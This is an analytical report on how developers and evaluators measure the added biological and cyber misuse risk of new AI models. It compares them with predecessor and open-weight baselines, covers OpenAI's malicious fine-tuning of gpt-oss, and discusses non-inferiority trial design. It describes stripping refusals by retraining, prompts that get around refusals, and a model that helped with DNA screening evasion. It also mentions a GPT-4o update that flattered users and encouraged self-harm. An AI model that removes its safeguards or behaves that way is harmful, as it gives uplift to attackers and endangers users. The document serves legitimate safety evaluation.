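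For models released after Mythos Preview, Anthropic has often set protections by comparing them with earlier models. It gave Sonnet 5 cyber safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 because Sonnet 5 was significantly less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5. It released Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5. Anthropic relied mostly on expert assessment to judge that Mythos 5.1 could not replace scarce experts in designing a novel weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside analysis, agreed but warned that fewer than ten experts may have taken part.

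### The same tests run on both models

Human trials take time and many participants. Evaluators can instead compare both models on the same tests, with the same tools and scoring. This measures what the models can do, which is often more than ordinary users get from them. Evaluators can also check safeguards with little effort by sending both models the same dangerous requests and counting refusals.

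Governments began this kind of testing early. In 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October under the same name as the older version. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards, and each institute ran its own tests. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), the institutes had not previously shared results from parallel tests of a model before its release. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* argued that the biology and safeguard results revealed significant shortcomings in the upgraded model. Comparing it with the older version could not have supplied that judgement.

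The institutes' next joint test, of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, already used the upgraded Sonnet as a baseline. They compared o1 with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST, the US standards agency, cautioned that these comparisons were meant only to assess relative improvements in ability.

A recent example with more detail comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its public release. OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full ability, but SecureBio chose its own methods. It tested versions built from the same underlying model with different safeguards:

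- one with the biological classifiers off, which still had the refusals trained into the model
- a "railfree" version with neither the classifiers nor the trained refusals
- versions with all the safeguards that ordinary users would encounter.

SecureBio compared these mainly with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's earlier flagship.

| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test and its updated version | About 61% on both, roughly 3 points higher |
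| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Modestly higher |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Lower |
| World-Class Biology (highly specialised knowledge) | Lower |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders, railfree versions | 69.8%, down from 72.8% |

The 61% scores come from the version with classifiers off and exclude questions the model refused. SecureBio concluded that the changes were mixed, with no distinct step change in biological ability. On its chart, GPT-6.2 Astra is level with Claude Opus 5.5 at the top of the Virology Capabilities Test. Human experts average 21.6% on that test, so GPT-6 Astra was already far above them. SecureBio's finding is good evidence that the release added little ability on these tests, but not that either model has little ability to help with misuse.

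The comparison of safeguards found a larger change, which a comparison of ability alone would have missed. With their classifiers off, earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request in the screening-evasion test. The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but SecureBio noted that a user could still apply that help to a harmful sequence. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. In the versions with production safeguards, the classifiers had blocked every request throughout. SecureBio still considered the trained refusals important, since a user might get past the classifiers or OpenAI might turn them off for trusted customers.

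### What can distort the comparison

Evaluators learn better ways to elicit results from models, so a predecessor's old score may reflect older methods. In one coding test, Anthropic more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance by giving it new supporting software. If a developer used such software for the new model and took the predecessor's score from an old report, much of the apparent gain could come from the software. Something similar may have happened on a test of reading scientific figures. Opus 4.5 scored 0.69 with a tool for enlarging parts of an image, while Anthropic had reported 0.46 for Opus 4.1 without mentioning such a tool.

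When test methods change, evaluators can retest the old model with the new methods to make the scores comparable. Even then, scores vary from run to run. Anthropic reported a score of 0.45 for Opus 4 on a set of creative biology questions in May 2025. Three months later, it reported 0.47 for Opus 4 and 0.48 for Opus 4.1, so the old model's score had changed by more than the difference between the two models.

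Evaluators can also fail to bring out the new model's full ability. *Review of the CB risk determination* estimated that human participants in one biological design test received two to ten times as many resources as Mythos 5.1, and suggested that the model's smaller allotment held it back. The same limit would hold back an older model less if that model could do little with extra resources, so giving both models equal resources can hide a real gain.

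A newer model may also have an unfair advantage if its training data include the answers to a published test. OpenAI addressed this concern in *Path to Astra* with a new cyber benchmark built from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. GPT-6 Astra still did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the gain is less likely to be due to memorised answers.

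**Safeguards.** The results for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's report came from a special access programme, not the version most customers use. They help measure the model's ability, but comparing them with an older model's results under ordinary restrictions would be unfair.

Leaving refused questions out of a score does not fully solve the problem. In an earlier assessment of an unreleased model, SecureBio found that only Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 beat it on two biology tests once scores were corrected for refusals. Those two models had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions, so they were scored on a different set. As a made-up example, if an old model refuses 50 of 100 questions and gets 30 of the rest right, while a new model answers all 100 and gets 55 right, their corrected scores are 60% and 55%. The new model looks weaker even though it gave 25 more correct answers. Evaluators can avoid this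 by testing versions of both models that don't refuse, as SecureBio did with the railfree versions. Where that isn't possible, they should at least compare the models on the questions that both answered.

**Saturated tests.** When the old model already gets nearly everything right, the new one has little room to improve. On a set of long cyberattack scenarios, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported an average success rate of 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On shorter network-attack tasks, the scores were 100% and 94%. This small gap doesn't rule out a large difference in ability, since scores can't exceed 100%. Irregular also found almost no difference in evading detection, 52% to 51%, but those scores left plenty of room for improvement.

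Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice benchmarks for biological risk. Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card drops the chemical and biological tests that Opus 4.5 had already saturated. This saves effort, but the replacement tests may have no earlier results for comparison. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a simulated laboratory test that does not yet have a threshold for concerning uplift. Running the older model on the same test would at least show whether the new one had improved.

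Incomplete reporting makes all these faults harder to spot. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared published reports with the STREAM reporting standard and found that the Opus 4 report at least partly met no more than 11 of 23 applicable criteria for any single test. Developers also reported the same benchmark differently, so a reader can't safely compare a predecessor's score from one report with a new model's score from another.

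A developer chooses which earlier model to compare a new one with, and its most recent model is not always its strongest. Opus 4.6 scored 0.52 on the virus task, slightly better than Opus 4 but clearly worse than Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview averaged 2.3 fewer critical failures than Opus 4.6 but only 1.3 fewer than Opus 4.5. Written descriptions can also mislead, as when Anthropic described Opus 4.5's score of 0.845 on one long virology task as exceeding Sonnet 4.5's 0.89. A developer can guard against these problems by publishing the scores of several earlier models, as Anthropic often does, and comparing the new one with the best of them.

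The strongest earlier model may be the wrong baseline if few people could use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model, Mythos Preview. This is useful evidence that Opus 4.8 had no abilities that Anthropic had not already assessed. But Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available when it introduced the model in April 2026, and a weaker model released to everyone can add more risk than a stronger one that only selected customers can use. The relevant predecessor for measuring the added risk of a public release is the best model that the public could already use.

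## Comparing a new model with the best open-weight model

Raman and colleagues noted that a developer can withdraw a closed model that serves as a baseline. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. OpenAI could stop distributing it but couldn't delete or repair those copies, so the model stays available as a baseline.

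People can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models for this purpose. They think enough further training will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make removing them burdensome. Evaluators who compare a new model with an open-weight one should therefore test the open-weight model with its refusals removed, or the new model's uplift will look larger than it is.

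Nobody centrally monitors the use of open-weight models, so researchers struggle to find out how widely people use them and for what. This makes it harder to estimate how many attackers would switch to one. Evaluators need to know this to turn a gap in test scores into an estimate of added risk.

The comparison is simplest when the new model is also open-weight. Attackers can then remove the safeguards from both models, which leaves ability as the main difference. OpenAI made this kind of comparison before releasing gpt-oss.

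### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI released two text-only models on 5 August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The same day, it published a study of the larger model, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025). Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated possible harms by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would modify. For example, the released gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long-answer questions about creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it further, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

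Wallace and colleagues called this further training "malicious fine-tuning". They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers then took the attacker's role, using the company's most effective training methods. They made one version that almost never refused unsafe requests, and found that it kept its general ability. They trained two others to be as capable as possible, one in biology, with access to web browsing, and one in hacking. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

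| Comparator | Kind of model | How OpenAI tested it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Thinking | Open-weight | No further training; prompts that get around refusals where necessary |
| Perplexity Deep Research | Commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek R1 | As a stand-in for an open-weight model with web browsing |
| OpenAI o3 | Closed | A version that does not refuse for biology; the ordinary version for cybersecurity, where it refused only 0.7% of the time |

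OpenAI included the open-weight models to show what gpt-oss would add to what anyone could already download. It used o3 as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from a closed model by evading its safeguards. OpenAI also used o3 as a reference point for absolute risk, because it had judged o3 to be below "High", the capability threshold in its safety framework. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already treated its closed model ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025.

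### What the tests found

OpenAI used four main biology tests. The first column of results compares the biology-trained version with o3, and the second compares it with the open-weight models.

| Test | Task | Expert score | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
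| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that people rarely write down | 80% | 1 point higher | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in 52 procedures that are not online | 36.4% | Lower | Significantly better than all three |

The expert scores are calculated in different ways. The 80% on Tacit Knowledge is the score of the experts' most common answers, while the 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the test report released with those models, gives the 80th-percentile score for Tacit Knowledge as 63%. Every model scored above 63% but below 80%, so whether the models outperform experts on this test depends on which expert score is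 used. No model reached the expert level on either test of finding errors in procedures.

In four more tests run by SecureBio, OpenAI's modified versions of gpt-oss did about as well on average as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the modified gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology, and that releasing it might add a small amount of new ability without significantly advancing the frontier. They also compared the other open-weight models with the released gpt-oss without browsing, the closest match to how they had tested those models. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near its level.

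In cybersecurity, they used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a player breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find hidden text, and five emulated networks that require a longer series of steps. On the hardest puzzles, the version trained for hacking scored 3 points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model could complete any of the network tasks without hints. Wallace and colleagues report some success with hints, but the model card reports none. They estimated that the version trained for hacking would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the hardest set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

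The training helped less in cybersecurity than in biology, where most of the gain had come from removing refusals and adding web browsing. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and browsing rarely helped to solve them. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. These results supported OpenAI's judgement in mid-2025 that gpt-oss was well below its High threshold for hacking. But OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, a closed model, in these tests, so the results don't show how much gpt-oss added to the help hackers could already get from open-weight models.

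### Outside checks and the decision to release

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR and Daniel Kang, an outside safety expert, to review its method before the release. They received an early draft of the study, non-public details of the training data, and results for o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI had modified in a similar way. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they marked as urgent. Among other changes, it replaced a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated models' performance and added TroubleshootingBench, whose questions could not have leaked into the models' training data.

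OpenAI declined an urgent recommendation to measure how much an open-weight model could help with what a closed model refuses to do. It replied that its closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks it used for testing, so the measurement would reveal little about malicious tasks. That may be right, but the study has no estimate for attackers who use gpt-oss together with a closed model. Jones and colleagues' work on combining models gives a reason to expect some extra risk from such attackers.

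OpenAI asked METR for recommendations on bringing out dangerous abilities and on further tests, limited to those OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days (METR, 2025). METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to let OpenAI review its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to the confidential draft, but METR says its conclusions didn't change.

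METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of its six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI first described a "holistic process" based on test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance but did not disclose them. The omission matters because o3 had already beaten the expert level on three of four biology tests. ProtocolQA was the exception, so METR thought a model's score on it might be especially important in deciding whether the model was High.

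SecureBio's comparison with open-weight models covered only DeepSeek R1-0528, and the software it used to give that model web browsing added some uncertainty. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include, so OpenAI ran those comparisons. The reviewers checked OpenAI's method, but the finding that gpt-oss was about level with the newest open-weight models depends on OpenAI's own tests.

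OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the modified gpt-oss had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that their findings "contributed to our decision to release the model". For the version presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) changed this line in the abstract to say that the findings led them to believe the net new harm was limited.

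OpenAI had two findings in favour of release. The model was below the High threshold, and it did not significantly advance what open-weight models could do. Outsiders can check part of the second finding by downloading the rival models and running similar tests, but they can't check the first in the same way because OpenAI has not published the thresholds.

### Unequal treatment of the rival models

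OpenAI gave its own model further training and web browsing but tested the rival open-weight models without either, except for the Perplexity product and SecureBio's test of DeepSeek. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that this underestimated the rivals' worst-case abilities and said they lacked the capacity to retrain every comparison model.

To see the effect on the estimate of added risk, let *N* be the new model's score as released and *N′* its score after further training. Let *R* and *R′* be the same two scores for the best rival. An attacker who can retrain either model gains *N′* − *R′* from the release, whereas OpenAI's main comparison measured *N′* − *R*. The two are related by

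*N′* − *R* = (*N′* − *R′*) + (*R′* − *R*).

The last term is the improvement the rival would have made with the same training. If it is positive, the comparison overstates what the release adds. Suppose, with invented scores, that further training raises the new model from 32% to 45% and would raise the rival from 30% to 38%. The release then adds 7 points for this attacker, but comparing the retrained new model with the unmodified rival gives 15.

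This error is on the cautious side for a developer that wants to show that a release adds little. Wallace and colleagues similarly note that if another model outperforms theirs despite these disadvantages, it probably is more capable. For the same reason, the small lead they found for gpt-oss in biology could shrink or disappear if the other models received equal treatment.

Comparing both models as released treats them equally but can introduce a different error. In the invented example, the new model gains 13 points from training and the rival gains only 8, so the 2-point difference between the released versions is 5 points smaller than the difference after training. If the rival gained more than the new model, the comparison would instead overstate the release's contribution. The finding that another open-weight model was at or near the level of the released gpt-oss on most tests is therefore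 weaker evidence about a determined attacker than about someone who uses the models unmodified.

How cautious the main comparison is also depends on how well OpenAI brought out gpt-oss's abilities. If OpenAI's training fell short of what an attacker could achieve, *N′* is too low, which could cancel out the advantage OpenAI gave its own model. Wallace and colleagues listed several ways this could have happened, including small training datasets and simple tools. An attacker might also restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The researchers tried some other techniques to improve the hacking scores, and none added more than 4 points. In biology, asking the model the same question many times and taking its most common answer did not help.

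A developer that compares its next model with the released version of gpt-oss will set the baseline too low, because attackers can modify gpt-oss. OpenAI kept its own modified versions private, so other developers would have to modify the model themselves to get a realistic baseline.

### Parity and absolute risk

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reviewed the biology results in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*. He accepted the results as strong evidence that gpt-oss was not much better than other open-weight models at helping with biological harm. He thought the total risk from models this capable mattered more than this comparison, because developers who judge themselves only against each other can end up in a race to the bottom.

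OpenAI did not rely on parity alone. It also concluded that gpt-oss was below High, but Greenblatt doubted that OpenAI's tests could rule out High. He guessed that there was a 25% chance that gpt-oss would turn out, in retrospect, to have met the High standard for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and a 35% chance for o3. If o3 might have been High, a score slightly below o3's is weak evidence of safety. Parity also reveals little about the level of risk. On Gryphon Free Response, OpenAI found that the rival models, like the versions of gpt-oss that don't refuse, seemed able to put together information on all five stages of creating a biological threat.

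Greenblatt also estimated that the release would cause about 2,000 additional deaths from bioterrorism in expectation. A 1-in-5,000 chance of an attack that kills 10 million people would give the same figure, so a release can add little to the risk and still cause many deaths in expectation. Greenblatt said that his number would be higher if OpenAI were the only developer, or if others were always at least as careful, because other models would then pose less risk to compare it with. He still thought that the release would save lives in the longer term, partly because open models help safety researchers, and he tentatively supported it.

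One commenter on Greenblatt's assessment thought that gpt-oss posed almost no risk, because it did worse on unusual or private tests than its published scores suggested, sometimes worse than much smaller open-weight models. Greenblatt found this plausible but said that other open-weight developers also tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Another commenter, who had worked in a laboratory, argued that the biology tests miss skills such as handling a pipette without contaminating a sample. That objection applies to every model in the comparison, so it weakens the tests as a measure of absolute risk more than as a ranking of models.

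Wallace and colleagues wrote that OpenAI could do little to reduce harm after an open-weight release, so it gave more weight than in previous releases to how far the model would change malicious capabilities relative to existing technology. OpenAI can limit the added risk from a closed model with monitoring and filters, but attackers get the full ability of an open-weight model. The central question is therefore how much that ability exceeds what attackers already have.

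The same fact also supports Greenblatt's concern. If OpenAI has overestimated the rival models or underestimated its own, it can't correct the mistake by withdrawing gpt-oss, so an error about absolute risk is more serious than it would be for a closed model. Wallace and colleagues accepted part of this argument, warning that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk because a series of open-weight releases could reach High or beyond without any one of them being a clear jump.

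### How quickly the baseline moves

The open-weight baseline changed while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss. At first, OpenAI mainly used DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss generally did better. After Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and judged them competitive with the modified gpt-oss. If OpenAI had finished testing before those releases, the modified gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance.

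The research institute Epoch AI tracks the gap between open and closed models with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, it reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months and about 7 points. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

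How far open-weight models lag depends on what evaluators measure. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, it was about seven months. Casper and colleagues cite a range of 6 to 12 months, but their sources date from 2024 and 2025. The AI newsletter Interconnects AI reports that the gap on Epoch's general index has stayed at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released R1. It warns that the choice of benchmarks can have a huge effect on the result, and that standard tests use simpler software than the tools the models are trained to use.

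If open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, a comparison between a new closed model and the best open-weight model stays valid for roughly that long at most. If a new closed model beats that baseline in January, an open-weight model of similar general ability may be available by the summer. Repeating the test would then show little added risk from the closed model, although the total risk would have grown.

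Epoch's index doesn't measure biological ability, where open-weight models could lag by more or less than they do on the index. Their developers might widen the gap in biology by removing dangerous material from training data, but OpenAI's attempt gave little sign that this works. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini on biology tests, even though OpenAI had cut back biological data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini.

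More direct evidence for biology comes from a RAND team that tested several open-weight models. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, said in a RAND interview that the open models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. She said that removing the open models' safeguards was cheap and "pretty trivial". Guerra didn't name the models or give scores, so we can't convert her description into a lag in months, but it is consistent with Epoch's finding that open models are not far behind. Her account also supports using the unsafeguarded version of an open-weight model as the baseline.

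Guerra stressed that getting information from a model is a small step towards an attack. Someone would still have to obtain materials, then design, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. RAND's team can't test that whole sequence, so it tests particular steps instead.

### Can a novice use the best open-weight model?

Guerra said that "many capable actors" could get a capable open-weight model and remove its safeguards, but novices may not be among them. OpenAI's definition of High concerns help for novices, yet the attacker in its study had technical expertise and a large budget. Wallace and colleagues noted that assembling some of the training data probably took more expertise than a novice has. A novice could benefit from such work only if somebody else did it and shared the result.

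People already share retrained versions of open-weight models that no longer refuse, and a novice needs only to find one and run it. Versions trained specifically for biological harm would be harder to make. A company could also increase a model's biological ability for legitimate reasons and publish the weights. METR mentions a hypothetical biology start-up that does this, and says that OpenAI considered such a case outside the scope of its review. The baseline for novices therefore depends partly on what other people choose to publish.

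The strongest open-weight models are often the hardest to run. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to fit on one specialist graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which few people have at home. The smaller gpt-oss-20b can run on a machine with as little as 16 gigabytes, but it makes more mistakes, which a novice is less likely than an expert to notice. Without web access or other tools, it scored 71.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 80.1% for the larger model. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it answered 6.7% correctly and 91.4% incorrectly, while the larger model answered 16.8% correctly and 78.2% incorrectly.

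People who lack the hardware to run the best open-weight model can cheaply rent computing power or use a commercial host, but someone who wants to avoid monitoring has a reason to settle for a weaker model on a private machine.

Web browsing was one of the main sources of OpenAI's gains in biology, so a novice who runs a model at home without a browsing tool will get less help than you would expect from the test scores. Neither version of gpt-oss can read images, so the novice also can't show it a photograph of a failed experiment. Zhang and colleagues found that even with a more capable model, novices often get less help than the model could give.

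Novices may struggle to set up the best open-weight model, so its test score can overstate how much it helps them. Suppose that 50% of novices succeed at a task with a new closed model that is easy to use. With the open-weight model, 40% succeed if experts set it up for them, but only 28% succeed if they set it up themselves. The closed model then adds 22 percentage points for novices working alone and 10 for those with expert help. Evaluators who report only the 10 points assume that every novice can find a skilled helper.

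The obstacles also shrink with time. Wallace and colleagues expected that, if AI kept improving at a similar pace, even small open-weight models could reach High. Hardware would then no longer be much of a barrier, because a model that novices can run at home would be dangerous enough. So a study that gives its control group a small open-weight model, chosen because novices can run it, needs to update that model about as often as a study that uses the best one.

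## Running and reading a trial whose control group also has AI

Giving the control group an AI model, whether the developer's last release or the best open-weight model, makes a trial more realistic but harder to run. The two groups will probably perform more alike, so researchers need more participants to detect a difference. They must also keep the control group from using the model being tested while letting it use a similar one, which is harder to enforce than a ban on all AI. A trial that compares AI with internet search usually aims to detect a benefit from AI, whereas a developer comparing a new model with an old one often hopes to find no difference, and small or careless trials tend to produce that result.

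### How many people the trial needs

When the outcome is pass or fail, researchers can estimate the number of people they need in each arm with a standard approximation:

*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates the researchers expect in the two arms. The value of *a* depends on the two-sided error rate they accept, which is the chance of declaring a difference, in either direction, when there is none. For a 5% error rate, *a* is 1.96. The value of *b* depends on the trial's power, which is its chance of detecting the expected difference if it is real. For 80% power, *b* is 0.84. With these values, (*a* + *b*)² is about 7.85.

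In the invented four-arm example used earlier, 45% of people succeed with the developer's previous model and 50% with the new one. The terms in square brackets then add up to 0.4975. Dividing by the square of the gap (0.05² = 0.0025) gives 199, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 1,560 people per arm.

| Control arm | Success in control arm | Success with new model | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
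| Internet search | 20% | 50% | 36 |
| Best open-weight model | 40% | 50% | 385 |
| Previous frontier model | 45% | 50% | 1,560 |

The number of people needed rises so quickly because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Shrinking the gap from 30 points to 5 multiplies that number by 36. The rest of the increase comes from the control arm's success rate, which is closer to 50%, where results vary most.

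Few laboratory trials could recruit on this scale. The Active Site trial offered each participant 39 sessions of four hours. On that schedule, two arms of 1,560 people each would require nearly half a million participant-hours.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

Suppose a developer compares its new model with the previous one using 36 people per arm, which would be enough if the control group had only internet search. If the true success rates are 50% with the new model and 45% with the previous one, the trial has only about a 7% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, even though the new model adds risk.

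If 18 of 36 people succeed with the new model and 16 of 36 with the old one, the observed difference is about 6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 17 points in the old model's favour to 29 points in the new model's favour. A 29-point rise would be almost as large as the whole gap between internet search and the new model in the example. The trial hasn't ruled out a rise that large, so it offers little support for a claim that the release adds no risk.

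A significance test checks whether the data are hard to reconcile with a difference of zero. A developer that wants to show its release adds little risk needs evidence against a large difference, which requires a different test.

### Fixing the largest acceptable increase beforehand

Medicine uses non-inferiority trials for this purpose. Doctors can't ethically give a placebo to seriously ill patients when an effective treatment exists, so they compare a new drug with the existing one. They try to show that the new drug is not worse by more than a set amount, called the margin. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains how to use the method to test how well drugs work, but does not cover their safety. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025),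 published as a draft for consultation, includes "non-inferior safety", where the aim is to show that a treatment does not raise the risk of a harmful reaction by an unacceptable amount.

Neither regulator discusses AI models, so applying their methods to misuse is an inference from medicine. The closest match is non-inferior safety, with success at the harmful task in place of the harmful reaction. The trial then has four steps:

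1. Before collecting data, fix the margin, the largest increase in success that would be acceptable.
2. Assume, as the hypothesis to be disproved, that the new model raises success by at least that much.
3. Run the trial and calculate an upper confidence limit for the increase.
4. Conclude that the increase is acceptably small only if the upper limit is below the margin.

Step 2 requires the developer to show that the model is acceptable. Having too few participants makes this harder, whereas in an ordinary trial it makes it harder to show that the model is dangerous.

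The sample-size formula still works with two changes. The value of *a* becomes 1.645 for a 5% one-sided error rate, since the developer only needs to rule out an increase. The gap to detect becomes the distance between the margin and the true difference. With a 5-point margin and both models truly at 45%, each arm needs about 6.18 × 0.495 ÷ 0.0025, or 1,220 people, for 80% power. The new model passes if its observed success rate is no more than about 1.7 points above the old model's.

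That is fewer than the 1,560 needed to detect a 5-point rise, because the one-sided error rate is more lenient. Both regulators normally use 2.5% for a one-sided test, which would bring the number back to about 1,550. The calculation also assumes that the models are equally good. If the new model is 2 points better, a trial with 1,220 people per arm has about a 44% chance of passing, even though a 2-point rise is within the margin.

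Four invented results show how the two tests can disagree when the margin is 5 points.

| Observed increase | 95% interval | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | −3 to +3 | No significant difference | Rules out a 5-point rise |
| 0 points | −12 to +12 | No significant difference | Does not rule out a 5-point rise |
| 2.5 points | +1 to +4 | Significant increase | Rules out a 5-point rise |
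| 8 points | +4 to +12 | Significant increase | Does not rule out a 5-point rise |

A developer would describe the first two results the same way after an ordinary test, although only the first supports a claim of little added risk. The third would pass a non-inferiority test even though the new model is measurably more dangerous. The FDA acknowledges that a new drug can likewise meet the standard while being shown to be worse than the existing one. If a developer then uses the new model as the comparator for its next trial, these accepted increases in risk can accumulate.

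### Choosing the margin

The 5-point margin in the example is arbitrary, and a real trial would need to justify its margin. EMA says a safety margin should rest on a clinical judgement, such as what increase in risk is acceptable. For misuse, that means working out how much harm a given rise in success would cause.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the risk-management group SaferAI, offers one way to justify a margin. It estimates risk from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage from each success. If there were ten attempts a year, a 5-percentage-point rise in the chance of success would mean one extra success every two years on average. Someone would still have to decide whether that is tolerable given the damage each success could do. The paper also mentions Righetti and Halstead's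 estimates of how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI raised the share of science undergraduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. Such estimates could also help to justify a margin.

Attackers' numbers and intentions are uncertain, so any such calculation will be rough. Raman and colleagues recommend building a margin of safety into risk thresholds for this reason. Here, that would mean testing against a smaller increase than the largest one thought tolerable. Halving that increase from 5 points to 2.5 would take four times as many people, about 4,900 per arm.

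A margin in percentage points can also become too generous if the task proves harder than expected. If only 5% of people succeed with the old model, a 5-point margin would allow the new one to double the success rate. Expressing the margin as a ratio would prevent this. The FDA says ratios may stay more stable than absolute differences in medical trials when the background rate of an outcome varies between populations.

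EMA calls it bad practice to choose a margin based on what is feasible to test. If no trial of feasible size can exclude an important difference, the sponsor should acknowledge that it can't demonstrate what it set out to show. Many developers would be in this position if they tried to rule out a 5-point rise with laboratory volunteers. They could still report the interval they obtained and rely on other evidence for the decision.

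### Could the trial have found a difference?

A trial has assay sensitivity if it could have detected a difference of a given size had one existed. FDA regulations have required sponsors to address this since 1985, because two drugs can give similar results either when both work or when neither does. Two AI models could likewise give similar results because they are equally helpful, or because the trial couldn't detect help from any model. That might happen if the task is so hard that almost everyone fails, if it is so easy that almost everyone succeeds, or if participants barely use the models.

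The EMA considers a three-arm trial scientifically best for comparing a new treatment with an existing one. The third group gets a placebo, and if the existing treatment beats the placebo by about as much as in earlier trials, the trial was probably sensitive enough. Doctors often can't justify a placebo group ethically, because its members go without a treatment known to work. Misuse trials can ethically include a group with only a search engine, because attempting a harmless laboratory task that way doesn't hurt anyone.

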